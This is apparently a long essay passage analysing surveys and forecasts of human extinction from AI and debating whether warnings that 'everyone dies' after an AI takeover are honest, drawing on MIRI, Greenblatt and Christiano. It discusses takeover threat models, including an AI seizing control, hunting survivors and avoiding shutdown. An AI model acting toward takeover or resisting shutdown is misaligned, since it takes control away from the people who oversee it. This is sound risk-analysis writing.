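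Harms also points out that the two alignment steps amount to a 91% chance that somebody will make these systems safe in time. Few people who gave 70% twice would have said 91% if asked directly. He says that a shutdown, which the blogger gave a 60% chance, would require the AI to do something frightening, people to notice, unite against it and win, and governments to then keep the technology banned. If each of these five steps has an 80% chance, the chance of all five is only 33%. Harms is using the kind of multiplication he has just criticised, so his 33% deserves no more trust than the blogger's 60%.

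Harms is more convincing when he says that a ban would not prove the book wrong, since its claim is conditional. Without the shutdown step, the blogger's numbers give a 7.2% chance of catastrophe once superintelligence exists (0.30 × 0.30 × 0.80), compared with 2.9% when that step is included. Harms thinks anyone below 5% is overconfident or uninformed, so whether that criticism applies to the blogger depends on whether the shutdown step is counted.

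The list of routes to disaster is also incomplete. The blogger separately estimates about 8% for disasters caused by people misusing AI, roughly three times his figure for misalignment. Harms argues that such a disaster could also make the book's title true, though he admits in a footnote that this comes close to defending a bold claim by retreating to a weaker one.

These corrections could raise the estimate from 2.6% to 10% or more, but not close to 90%. For five safeguards to have a 90% chance of all failing, each would have to fail about 98% of the time, given that the others had failed. Someone might believe this if they thought a single deep difficulty would defeat every safeguard at once, which is roughly what people at MIRI think.

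### Agreement about confidence, disagreement about danger

Even some of the book's defenders think its authors are too sure. Zvi calls them overconfident and, in *Book Review*, says he would add "probably" before "dies". Raymond Arnold, who defended the title in *The title is reasonable*, thinks it is probably true but is less confident than Yudkowsky and Soares. Harms says it is fair to criticise Yudkowsky for overconfidence. He adds that non-experts make a mistake if one short book on a controversial subject leaves them as pessimistic as its authors. In his view, the book argues that everyone will die, not that readers should be more than 90% sure of it.

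That distinction helps explain why a short book contains less evidence than its authors have. It doesn't fully answer the critics, because showing only that everyone might die does not establish that everyone will. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research made this point to Bensinger. He thought the authors had chosen to emphasise a very strong claim and failed to justify it, so reviewers were entitled to respond to that claim.

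Shlegeris, Greenblatt and Christiano agree with MacAskill and the blogger that "everyone dies" is too confident, but the five are not equally afraid of a takeover. MacAskill says he is more optimistic than the first three. He has put existential risk from AI at 1% to 10%, and he describes a risk of 1% to 40% as "high, but not extremely high".

How much a critic fears takeover doesn't determine what they want done either. The blogger calls himself a "rosy optimist", but he thinks the world should do far more to prevent an AI catastrophe and urges readers to work on alignment. MacAskill favours an "everything and the kitchen sink" approach, including ways to slow AI development during its most explosive period, but he leans slightly towards thinking that faster progress now would be good because society would recognise the danger sooner. Marcus wants governments to be more concerned. Kraus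 warns sceptics not to declare victory, since even a small chance of extinction is arguably too high.

Collier also wants work on AI safety but rejects the book's remedy. Yudkowsky and Soares would make it illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. Collier calls such proposals draconian and thinks they follow from the doubtful belief that a single AI will suddenly outgrow all control. Barnett and colleagues consider the book a poor guide to public policy. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* objects to a plan that would "effectively outlaw promising AI progress".

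Bensinger at first thought MacAskill opposed government action, but apologised after Shlegeris and others told him that MacAskill feared a takeover and was open to regulation. Bensinger then said that MIRI cared far more about agreement on monitoring chips and being able to halt development than about whether the risk was 20%, 50% or worse. MacAskill still objected to the book's strategy. He had recently tried to persuade a potential donor, who was rich enough to double philanthropic spending on AI safety, to start funding it. The donor took the risk of takeover very seriously but thought "AI safety" meant stopping AI development, and dismissed that as a dumb idea that would never happen.

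## What surveys and forecasts say about extinction

In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a 5% chance of human extinction from AI or something comparably bad. People arguing about AI often cite this as a 5% chance of extinction, but the answers don't show how much of the 5% was for extinction alone. Studies that cover only extinction are rare, and the best known is from 2022.

### The newest forecasts

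The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies how well people predict things, regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good records in forecasting contests. Between 19 May and 10 June 2026, it asked them about global catastrophes that AI directly causes. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* defines a catastrophe as the death, within five years, of more than 10% of the people alive at the start, which would be at least 800 million people today.

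The experts gave separate forecasts for two scenarios. In the slow one, AI remains a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical tasks by 2030. The table shows the median expert's probability of an AI catastrophe.

| Scenario | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

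These numbers are upper limits on the probability of extinction rather than forecasts of it, because they also cover disasters that would leave seven billion people alive. Anyone who answers consistently must think AI is at least as likely to kill a tenth of humanity as to kill everyone, unless they expect humanity to die out very slowly. The median expert's probability of extinction by 2100 should therefore be no higher than 10%, even with rapid progress.

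These forecasts don't put an upper limit on the probability of AI takeover. If misaligned AI seized power and killed one person in twenty, humanity would have lost control of its future, but too few people would have died to meet the institute's threshold. A forecaster who expected exactly that outcome could honestly put the chance of meeting the threshold at 1%.

The estimates depend heavily on how much harm counts as a disaster. The same panel's median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. Some forecasters wrote that they expected such smaller disasters to lead to protective rules before anything killed a tenth of humanity. If they are right, the chance of extinction is lower still, but the institute's summary includes no estimate of it.

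### The 5% figure

AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, has surveyed AI researchers several times since 2016. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports the 2023 round, which was sent to people who had published the year before at one of six leading AI venues. About 18,500 of the email addresses worked, and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15%. To keep the survey short, each person saw only some of the questions. Those asked about extinction saw one of three versions of the question.

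| What the researchers gave a probability for | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing the outcome | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the outcome | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| Future AI advances causing the outcome within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

In all three versions the outcome was "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The means are much higher than the medians because a minority of researchers gave very high probabilities.

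The question joins several outcomes with "or", so an answer doesn't show how likely the respondent thinks extinction is. One researcher might think there is a 5% chance that AI kills everyone and no chance of anything else on the list. Another might put extinction at 0.5% and permanent rule by AI at 4.5%. Both would answer 5%. The figure is again an upper limit, and the estimate for extinction alone could be anywhere at or below it.

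Researchers could also interpret the word "similarly" differently. One who thinks that life under AI rule could be comfortable might not consider it as severe as extinction and so leave it out, while another might count any permanent loss of control. The answers therefore don't measure disempowerment, in the sense used so far, any better than they measure extinction.

Grace and colleagues also asked nearly all respondents a broader question about how likely it is that the long-run effect on humanity will be "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)", assuming that machines will one day do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The median answer was again 5%, and the mean was 9%. Extinction is only an example in this question, and a respondent could have had a lasting global dictatorship in mind. They suggest that most of the "extremely bad" outcomes may be extinction or severe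 disempowerment, because the answers resemble those to the other questions. That is reasonable, but it doesn't separate the probability of extinction from that of disempowerment.

A second reason to treat the figures loosely is that the wording of the question seems to have affected the answers. The second version in the table got a higher probability than the first, even though it should have got a lower one, because losing control of AI is just one of the ways AI advances could lead to the outcome. Different people answered each version, but the groups were random and fairly large, so the most likely explanation is that mentioning a loss of control made the danger easier to picture. Grace and colleagues cite a far more extreme case, in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed almost a millionfold depending on how the question was worded.

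### How "or" disappears

News reports soon omitted half of the survey question. IT Brew's *What's so scary about AI besides human extinction* (2024) gave 5% as the experts' average estimate of the chance that AI advances cause human extinction. A review article, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), reported the third row of the table as a mean "14.4% extinction risk within 100 years", but correctly warned that definitions of "doom" vary.

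Grace and colleagues are partly to blame. Their abstract refers to outcomes "as bad as human extinction", but they put these results under the heading "How likely is AI to cause human extinction?" and captioned the table in the same way, so a journalist who copied the heading would misreport the results.

Other estimates of broader outcomes have also been reported as estimates of extinction. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) attributes to Ord a one in six chance of human extinction by 2100, with AI contributing about ten percentage points. Ord's estimate was for existential catastrophe, a broader category. The paper also gives a forecast from Metaculus, a website where anyone can make predictions. In March 2026, its users put the chance of extinction "or almost extinction" by 2100 at 5% on average, with AI contributing about three percentage points. That is much closer to an extinction forecast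 than the AI Impacts figure, although "almost extinction" allows for some survivors.

Shendruk (2026) complains in *Stop trusting the extinction math* that a p(doom) sounds scientific but has no data behind it. Shendruk defines p(doom), an informal term, as the probability that AI causes human extinction. This definition fits Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, which prompted the article, because he specified that AI would kill all humans. It does not fit the P(doom) of Cappelen and his colleagues, which includes futures in which billions of people are alive. People's positions in a ranking by p(doom) can therefore depend as much on how they define the term as on how worried they are.

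Researchers are still using the combined question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) put a slightly reworded version to the audience of an event at Harvard, where the median answer beforehand was in the 40–60% range. People who choose to attend such an event are likely to be more worried than most. But because the question also covers outcomes other than extinction, someone in the audience could have picked 40–60% while expecting every human to live.

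### Who answered

The AI Impacts figures are too high if worried researchers were more likely to reply. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reported that Thomas Dietterich, a well-known computer scientist, refused to take part because he thought many of the questions assumed the outlook of people who fear existential risk. Others may have done the same, but the invitations described the subject only vaguely and offered $50 for taking part, which would attract people with no interest in extinction. Grace and colleagues looked for signs that respondents were unusual and found none large enough to change the results much.

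People can also know how to build AI without knowing what it would do with total power. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that only 21% had heard of "instrumental convergence", the usual name for the starting point of MIRI's argument, that an AI with almost any aim would seek resources and resist being switched off. Someone can reject that argument without knowing the term, but a median estimate from people who have mostly never met the argument is weak evidence of whether it is sound.

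The results are also getting old. AI Impacts ran its survey again in 2024, but its *FAQ* still described the results as "coming soon" in October 2025. In November 2026, Sandle reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. In 2023, about 35% had told Grace and colleagues that slower progress would make them most optimistic. The two questions are too different to compare strictly, and neither measures how many researchers expect anyone to die, because researchers, like the employees who signed "Pacing the Frontier", can want a slowdown for many reasons.

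### Asking about extinction alone

The Forecasting Research Institute had already separated extinction from lesser disasters in a tournament that ran from June to October 2022. The institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other dangers made forecasts, argued about them in teams and then revised them.

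They considered extinction separately from catastrophe, which again meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. The organisers defined extinction as a fall in the world's population to below 5,000. This is very nearly the strict sense, though it would wrongly include a future in which AI kept 3,000 people in a shelter.

The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. The experts in the first two rows are the specialists in AI.

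| Outcome by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |

Both groups thought AI was several times as likely to cause a catastrophe as to cause extinction. The AI experts' 3% is probably the closest thing to a true version of the popular claim, and it is not far below 5%. But the group was small, the tournament ended a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the superforecasters' figure was about an eighth as large.

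The experts and superforecasters had four months to persuade each other, with incentives to share their best arguments. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that neither group materially changed the other's views. Their accuracy so far doesn't show which group to trust, either. By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's shorter-term questions had answers, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall.

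Both groups had underestimated AI. The superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance, and the experts 8.6%, that an AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. This is a reason to expect superintelligence sooner than they did, but it doesn't show that they were wrong about what a superintelligence would do.

### Why forecasters disagree

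The Forecasting Research Institute then gathered 22 people from the two camps to find out why they disagreed so much. In its *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%.

"Existential catastrophe" was defined more narrowly here than in Ord's work, as extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse" in which, for at least a million years, either the world economy stays below $1 trillion a year or the population stays below one million. A world in which AI permanently ruled eight billion people would not qualify.

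One reader who feared a takeover told the institute that this definition captured only about a quarter of the AI catastrophes they expected, because they saw no reason for the economy or the population to shrink so far in a typical takeover. Someone with that view who gave the study's answer of 20% would have to put the chance of takeover at about 80%. A newspaper that reported the 20% as the level of concern about AI would understate that person's fear of takeover fourfold, and one that called it the chance of takeover would misstate what the study measured.

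Weeks of discussion again changed few minds. The participants looked for questions whose answers, known before 2030, would bring the groups' forecasts closer, such as whether an independent evaluator would find that AI systems could copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap by only about one percentage point.

The two groups agreed much more about the distant future. When the question covered the next thousand years, and included major declines in population and very low wellbeing as well as extinction, the sceptics' median rose to 30% and the concerned group's to 40%. So the sceptics doubted that AI would destroy humanity this century, but they weren't confident that it would turn out well. Because the new question changed both the deadline and the outcome, the numbers don't show whether the sceptics thought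 extinction was far off or thought some people would probably survive.

### Whether killing everyone is hard

One argument for low extinction forecasts is that the last people are much harder to kill than the first. A disaster that killed 99.9% of humanity would leave eight million people. One that killed all but one person in a million would leave 8,000, which would still not count as extinction in the 2022 tournament.

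The survivors would disproportionately be isolated people, such as those on remote islands, submarine crews, staff at Antarctic research stations and communities that avoid outsiders. A virus spreads through contact, so it might never reach them, and the isolation that protected them from one plague would probably protect them from a second. Nuclear war would spare many places that nobody has a reason to bomb. An attacker would need a separate plan to kill these people, and might not bother, since a few thousand scattered survivors could hardly threaten it.

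The reply is that a superintelligence, unlike a virus, could find and kill the survivors. Once it had won, it could search for them indefinitely with satellites and drones. It might not need to search, since the heat and pollution that MIRI's researchers expect from its factories would reach the islanders too.

This reply is convincing for a completed takeover by an AI that can run an industrial economy without people, but weaker for other disasters. If terrorists used an obedient AI to design a plague, nobody would be left in charge to hunt survivors. An AI that struck too early could cripple itself by killing the people who keep its power stations and chip factories running. In these cases, the difficulty of reaching everyone is a good reason to consider extinction much less likely than catastrophe.

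Once an AI has completed a takeover, whether people survive depends much more on its motives than on how hard it is to kill everyone, which is why Christiano and Greenblatt base their case for survivors on motives. A forecaster who gives extinction a low probability only because killing everyone is hard has not yet answered MIRI's argument.

### The question nobody has put to experts

None of these studies asked for the probability of extinction given an AI takeover, and no published expert survey or forecasting tournament seems to have done so. The second AI Impacts version comes closest, but it asks whether losing control would cause extinction or severe disempowerment, and a permanent loss of control arguably is disempowerment. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* asks about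 the combined risk that humans lose control of AI and that this leads to a catastrophe, although the first could happen without the second.

We can't reliably work out the chance of extinction given an AI takeover from the 2022 tournament. The AI experts gave 3% to extinction and 12% to catastrophe, and 3 ÷ 12 is 25%, which matches Greenblatt's guess. But the match could easily be a coincidence, because the tournament's figures are about disasters that kill many people, while his is about takeovers. Suppose that out of 100 takeovers, 25 would kill everyone, 45 would kill more than a tenth of humanity but not everyone, and 30 would kill fewer. The chance of extinction given takeover is 25%, but the chance given a catastrophe is 36% (25 ÷ 70), because the 30 milder takeovers don't count as catastrophes. Including 30 catastrophes in which people misuse AI and some survive would bring the second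 figure back to 25% (25 ÷ 100). Dividing one group median by another is also unreliable, since the expert with the median answer to one question may be far from the median on the other.

To measure how likely an AI takeover would be to kill everyone, someone would have to ask the same people for two probabilities: that a takeover happens, and that everyone dies if it does. Until then, the published figures for the second probability are the guesses of a few individuals, from Greenblatt's 25% to the more than 90% that MIRI's forecast implies.

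## When a short warning is honest

No one has measured how likely human extinction would be if AI took over, so people who warn the public have to rely on their own estimates. "Everyone dies" matches what Soares expects but contradicts Greenblatt's estimate, so whether the warning is honest depends partly on who gives it.

### Lying, overclaiming and misleading

People lie when they try to deceive by saying something they believe is false. They overclaim when they state something more confidently than their evidence supports, even if they sincerely believe it. They mislead when they use true statements to create a false impression.

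In *Logic and Conversation*, the philosopher Paul Grice (1975) listed rules that people expect each other to follow in conversation, including rules against lying ("Do not say what you believe to be false") and overclaiming ("Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence"). Grice also thought that people expect each other to give as much information as the conversation needs. Someone who hears "some of the passengers survived" will infer that others died, because a speaker who knew that everyone had survived would have said so. A speaker can exploit this expectation to mislead.

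The usual example of misleading without lying is a story about St Athanasius, whose pursuers met him on a river and, not recognising him, asked where Athanasius was. He replied that Athanasius was not far away, and they hurried on. Many people feel that this was better than lying. Jennifer Saul argues in *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012) that misleading is not generally better, because the speaker is trying to produce the same false belief. Her argument seems right for public warnings, since listeners act on what they come to believe. But speakers are responsible only for impressions they could reasonably foresee, and not for the misreading of someone like Schneier, who overlooked the word "extinction".

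These definitions assume that a speaker either believes a claim or doesn't, but most people who warn about AI are somewhere in between. Someone who puts the chance that everyone dies at 25% thinks "everyone dies" is probably false, and would be lying if they said it to convince people. Someone at 50% neither believes nor disbelieves it. They would certainly be overclaiming if they said it, but they wouldn't be lying on the traditional definition, although some philosophers also count it as a lie to state something one doesn't believe. Someone at 95% can say it sincerely, but would still be overclaiming if their 95% rested on weak arguments.

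### How sure a speaker must be to say "will"

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which reviews climate research for governments, has a scale that defines likelihood words numerically. The table shows most of the scale and where three estimates of P(extinction | takeover) would fall on it.

| Term | Probability | Estimate in this range |
|---|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% | |
| Extremely likely | 95–100% | |
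| Very likely | 90–100% | MIRI's forecast, which implies more than 90% |
| Likely | 66–100% | |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% | The most that Christiano's figures allow, about 50% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% | Greenblatt's guess, about 25% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% | |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | |

The panel lets its authors drop these terms and state a finding as fact only if the evidence is overwhelming. By that standard, nobody could say "everyone dies" about an event with no precedent. Ordinary speech is looser. People say "the train leaves at nine" even though they know trains are sometimes cancelled, and MIRI's poison comparison relies on the same habit.

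Even in ordinary speech, a high probability does not always justify an unqualified statement. If a lottery ticket has a one in a million chance of winning, it would still be odd to tell its owner, before hearing the result, that the ticket had lost. Philosophers use this example to argue that an unqualified statement implies knowledge, not just a high probability. An unqualified claim about AI could therefore lead listeners to think that somebody has established what a superintelligence would do.

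In 2024, MIRI's communications strategy led to an argument between Greenblatt and several people at MIRI about how confident someone must be for a short warning to be honest. Gretta Duleba, MIRI's communications manager, published the strategy on 29 May. She called it a "central truth" that "building misaligned smarter-than-human systems will kill everyone", and wrote that MIRI was "simply telling the truth as we know it". Greenblatt objected in the comments that an AI takeover would probably not kill literally everyone, though he saw a substantial chance that it would kill at least a billion people.

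Another commenter thought that someone 99.99% sure of an event could reasonably save words by saying that it will happen, as long as they gave their real estimate whenever the subject came up. Greenblatt accepted this and suggested a much lower threshold. He wrote that MIRI's leaders could honestly say that a takeover by misaligned AI "will kill literally everyone" if they put the chance of that above 75%.

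A writer at MIRI had a stricter rule. They would not feel comfortable saying that AI "is going to kill everyone" if they thought humanity had even a 10% chance of a small future on an asteroid, in an alien zoo or around a single star, and they thought such outcomes were far less likely than that. A comment from MIRI's side of the same discussion similarly said that MIRI's staff would not be comfortable with the phrase if they thought AI was likely to leave a few humans biologically alive.

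The critic's rule was therefore looser than the one that one of MIRI's own writers wanted. If a well-calibrated person made 100 flat claims, each with a credence of 75%, about 25 would be false. At 90%, about ten would be. The stricter rule suits public warnings better. A listener in a conversation can ask how sure the speaker is, but someone reading a headline or a book cover can't, and most people would want to know about a one in four chance that some of humanity survives.

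### What MIRI's leaders believe

Greenblatt doubted that Yudkowsky and Soares met even his own threshold. He based this on conversations with Soares and on things both men had written, such as Yudkowsky's statement that he sometimes mentions the possibility of people being "stored and sold to aliens a billion years later". Elsewhere, Greenblatt wrote that the two seemed "somewhat disingenuous" because they often talked about everyone dying but would admit under questioning that some people might plausibly survive.

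The commenter who had proposed the 99.99% example replied that someone could say all this and still think extinction very likely, and that they would be very surprised if either man's figure was below 75%. Greenblatt granted that the quotations did not prove his point.

The public evidence mostly supports the commenter. Soares's doubt about going above 90% suggests a figure not far below it, and MIRI's later answer to readers of the book suggests something similar. People can privately believe weaker claims than they publish, but Greenblatt's impressions from conversation are weak grounds for accusing anyone of doing so.

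Greenblatt also complained of overclaiming, and this complaint is stronger because it doesn't depend on what anyone privately believes. He wrote that MIRI's leaders had not made a case for extinction that addressed the trade argument. He thought Soares's posts focused on whether humans could bargain for a large share of the universe and gave little attention to the tiny share they would need to survive. When pressed, Soares said he hadn't thought much about which of these strange futures was most likely.

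A commenter who appears to be Habryka said he usually set the trade argument aside in such discussions because he found it "loopy" and because it depended on how well people did at aligning AI. But he agreed that it mattered for predicting whether AI would kill literally everyone. It is reasonable to set aside a difficult argument to keep a conversation manageable, but not to then state a conclusion that depends on the argument being wrong.

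Soares told Christiano that he didn't try to make audiences as confident as he was. In a 30-minute talk, he usually hoped to persuade people that the chance of an existential catastrophe within 20 years was above 5%, without hiding that his own estimate was far higher. This is a good way to avoid overclaiming because listeners can see both how sure he is and how much he thinks a short talk can establish, though a book title is too short to make that distinction.

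### Greenblatt's comparison with Putin

Some people who worry about AI call their work "notkilleveryoneism", a half-joking name for trying to stop AI from killing everyone. Greenblatt thought the name was misleading if the people using it did not expect a typical AI takeover to kill everyone.

He asked readers to imagine someone who claims to work on preventing Vladimir Putin from killing everybody in the United States. A sensible listener would ask whether this person expected Putin to do that. The person would have to say no, and explain that they mostly wanted to stop Putin from gaining power because it could lead to a conflict that killed more than ten million people. Their claim would describe something they did want to prevent, but mislead listeners about what they expected.

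Greenblatt meant to compare only the two ways of talking, not the two dangers, but the comparison is still somewhat unfair to people who share his estimates. Hardly anyone thinks there is a serious chance that Putin will kill every American, whereas Greenblatt gives extinction a 25% chance after a takeover. People also name causes after outcomes they don't necessarily expect. Those who work in fire prevention, for example, don't expect most houses to burn down. The comparison applies best to people who chose the name without considering whether anyone might survive.

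Greenblatt didn't mind people saying that there was a more than 90% chance of AI killing everyone, as long as they had seriously considered the counterarguments. He was mainly concerned that many people had weighed the arguments against an AI takeover but simply assumed that everyone would die in one.

In response to Greenblatt's objection, one writer changed his statement that people like him were unhappy "about AI killing all humans" to "about the possibility of AI killing all humans". He also added a link to the objection beside his claim that nobody in the debate was being disingenuous. He then searched his earlier writing for mistakes and saw nothing he needed to change, because he had nearly always used the word "extinction" to say something like "there is a serious extinction risk and we should work to reduce it". Someone can honestly say this and still think a takeover would probably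 leave survivors.

### Whether a brain scan counts as a survivor

When Soares said that everyone would die, he saw little need to mention that aliens might one day run people's brain scans. He thought most people would call that outcome death, and he also thought it was unlikely.

Christiano persuaded Soares that leaving out the possibility of survival could mislead people. Soares said he was considering a footnote to explain that "I expect everyone to die" didn't necessarily rule out simulations of those people being run later, and that he did not find this very comforting. He asked Christiano whether the footnote would satisfy him.

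Christiano replied that the distinction mattered if an AI cared about people only enough to spend a trillionth of its resources on them. If it would spend a billionth, he said, "I don't even think the humans have to die." Readers would learn from the footnote about scans, but not about the more important possibility that people might still be alive in their own bodies.

Greenblatt largely agreed with Soares about the scans. He thought it was fine to describe a future as "killing literally everyone" even if the AI preserved some people as scans and sold them to aliens, though he wanted a caveat in some places. In the 2024 discussion, a MIRI commenter estimated about a 50% chance that the AI would not keep any scans long-term. If it did keep some, the commenter estimated less than a 1% chance that aliens would buy them and a flourishing human civilisation would result.

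Some cases are harder to classify as death or survival. In the comments on Redwood Research's post, Greenblatt agreed that someone who is scanned is dead if nobody ever runs the scan. He was less sure what to say if an AI scans someone without permission and they are glad of it a month later. One reader thought most people, with their present beliefs, would consider this closer to death than to survival, and suggested a poll to find out. Another expected that many religious people would rather die an ordinary death, hoping their souls would live on, than be a scan in an alien zoo.

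These choices can change a forecast considerably. Suppose someone thinks that after a takeover there is a 25% chance that nobody survives in any form, a 30% chance that people survive only as scans, and a 45% chance that some survive in their bodies. The chance that everyone dies is 25% for a listener who counts scans as survivors and 55% for one who doesn't. On the climate panel's scale, 25% is "unlikely" and 55% is "about as likely as not".

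Greenblatt's own estimates also depend on what counts as extinction. After his post appeared, he raised his estimate of the chance that industrial expansion would kill most people, or do something as bad to them, from about 25% to 35%. He said that uncertainty about what counts as extinction explained much of the change. He put the chance of something "effectively like extinction" at perhaps 25%.

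Most people don't think of a scan of a person as a living person, so a speaker can usually leave scans out of a short warning. It is harder to justify leaving out the possibility that some people might still be physically alive.

### When the stated reason is not the main one

Some people who warn that everyone will die are more worried about losing humanity's long-term future. If humanity survived and kept control, it might eventually settle other galaxies and support far more people than have ever lived. For someone who gives great weight to that future, losing it could be far worse than the deaths of eight billion people. This is why Soares treats survival in an alien zoo as a side issue.

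MIRI's leaders would oppose an AI takeover almost as strongly whether or not anyone survived, so the answer had little effect on their decisions. Greenblatt thought this helped explain why MIRI had looked so little into the question. But the answer could affect other people's decisions.

One commenter under MIRI's strategy post put the chance of disaster below 20% and opposed shutting down AI research, largely because he cared about people alive today. He expected advanced AI to greatly reduce deaths from other causes. Another commenter asked in reply whether most people would accept a 20% chance of dying within five years in return for an 80% chance of much longer lives and radically better technology. This second commenter conceded that many would, but thought half or more might refuse.

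Suppose superintelligence has a 40% chance of taking over. If a takeover would kill half of humanity on average, as Greenblatt estimates, each person has about a 20% chance of dying in one. If a takeover would instead have a 95% chance of killing everyone, each person's chance of dying is at least 38%. Someone who would accept the first risk might well refuse the second. To someone who mainly cares about the distant future, the two cases look much the same, because humanity has a 40% chance of losing that future in both. If that person exaggerated the number of deaths in a warning, their own view of what to do wouldn't change, but they would mislead listeners who care most about their own chance of dying.

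The MIRI writer with the 10% rule admitted that there was "something weird" about focusing on extinction while caring more about the distant future. But they cared a great deal about both, and the thought of their family, their friends and everyone else dying soon upset them badly, even if they considered losing the distant future worse philosophically. They did not feel bad about emphasising a prediction they believed, but they felt obliged to mention the long-term future fairly often, even if it did not fit into a 60-second explanation.

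They had also flagged this as a subject on which they might later be tempted to deceive people. If MIRI came to expect that humanity would lose its future but that everyone would live, they wanted it to change its message, even if the new one was less punchy. This commitment is useful because it lets outsiders test MIRI's honesty if its forecasts change.

Another commenter went further and thought the reasons a person gives should be the reasons that actually move them. One informal test of honesty lets people leave out anything their audience wouldn't be surprised to learn they had left out. The commenter argued that a clever advocate could pass this test and still choose facts to produce a particular decision instead of to inform people.

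That standard is too demanding if it requires every warning to include the speaker's whole philosophy. A doctor can warn a smoker about lung cancer without explaining that they worry more about the cost to the health service, but the doctor still needs good evidence for the claim about cancer. A speaker who is mainly worried about distant galaxies may likewise talk to the public about deaths, but should then estimate the number of deaths as carefully as if deaths were their main concern.

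### Four warnings from three speakers

The table applies these points to four common warnings, each considered for three hypothetical speakers. All three think superintelligence, if built, has a 40% chance of taking over, but they put the chance that a takeover would kill everyone at 95%, 50% and 25%. Unless otherwise noted, each warning is judged as a description of what a takeover would do.

| Warning | 95% speaker | 50% speaker | 25% speaker |
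|---|---|---|---|
| "Everyone dies" | Honest about a takeover, but not about building superintelligence | Overclaims | Lies, if they want people to believe it |
| "Could cause extinction" | True, but much too weak | Honest | True, but misleading if they mention nothing else |
| "Could kill billions" | Misleads, since they expect no survivors | True, but too weak | Honest |
| "Could permanently take control from humanity" | Misleads by omitting the deaths | True, but omits the deaths | True, and describes what they most expect, but omits the deaths |

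Even the most pessimistic of the three speakers can honestly say "everyone dies" about a takeover, but not "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", because they put the chance that building superintelligence leads to extinction at only 38% (0.40 × 0.95). To raise that chance to 75%, they would have to put the chance of a takeover at 79% or more, and to raise it to 90%, at about 95%. The speaker who puts the chance of extinction after a takeover at 50% could not reach either threshold, even if they were certain that a superintelligence would take over.

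A warning that uses "could" can be true and still mislead. If someone expects a takeover to kill everyone but says it "could kill billions", listeners will assume the speaker expects billions of others to survive. If the 25% speaker says a takeover "could cause extinction", listeners will assume they expect no survivors, when in fact they put extinction at 10% overall (0.40 × 0.25) and a takeover with survivors at 30%. They can avoid giving the wrong impression by mentioning both possibilities.

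Two of the speakers could honestly say, "AI could permanently take control from humanity, and that might kill billions of people, or everyone." The 95% speaker would have to change the ending to "and that would almost certainly kill everyone." Neither sentence is much longer than the flat claim.

Greenblatt prefers to talk about the chance of a "violent misaligned AI takeover", where "violent" means that many people die or are harmed. He used the phrase in a question to Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who he understood to put the chance of misaligned AI killing all humans by 2032 at about one in a million. Greenblatt pointed out that Achiam might have chosen such a low number because he thought sufficiently powerful AI would not exist by then, because he thought misalignment would be too mild to cause a takeover, or because he thought a takeover would leave survivors. Asking about violent takeover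 rules out the last explanation, so the answer shows more clearly whether someone fears losing control to AI.

The phrase is less suitable for the general public, because "misaligned" needs explaining. Greenblatt suggested a plainer version to MIRI, "AIs might violently takeover the world". Duleba thought this sounded like the *Terminator* films, in which "plucky humans" band together and defeat the machines, and she wanted to convey "a total loss of control". She was right that the wording could suggest a winnable war, but adding "permanently" would fix that, and a warning about total loss of control doesn't need to predict that everyone dies. Duleba also found it implausible that AI would keep humans physically alive, so "kill everyone" was an honest choice for her, though it would not be for someone who wanted to convey only the loss of control.

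Another reader defended MIRI's simpler message, arguing that hardly anyone would care whether an AI killed everybody or left a few people alive for some obscure purpose. That is a fair reason to ignore a future in which a handful of people survive in an alien zoo, but not one in which billions survive. The reader suggested saying that AI "might quite possibly kill everyone", which is much weaker than saying that it will.

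### Warnings that are too weak

In 2026, Bensinger accused Anthropic of misleading people in the opposite direction. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in an on-stage interview that there was a 25% chance "things go really, really badly". Bensinger complained that nobody outside the field would know what that meant. He also objected to Amodei telling lawmakers that the "abstract and distant nature of long-term risks" made them hard to address through policy, because Amodei expected very powerful AI within a few years.

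Greenblatt, who thinks MIRI exaggerates, also criticised an essay by Amodei. He wrote that people who skimmed it might not realise how much Amodei thought was at stake, and that a substantial chance of most humans being killed "should be jarring". His two criticisms are consistent because he wanted the public to hear what each speaker actually believed.

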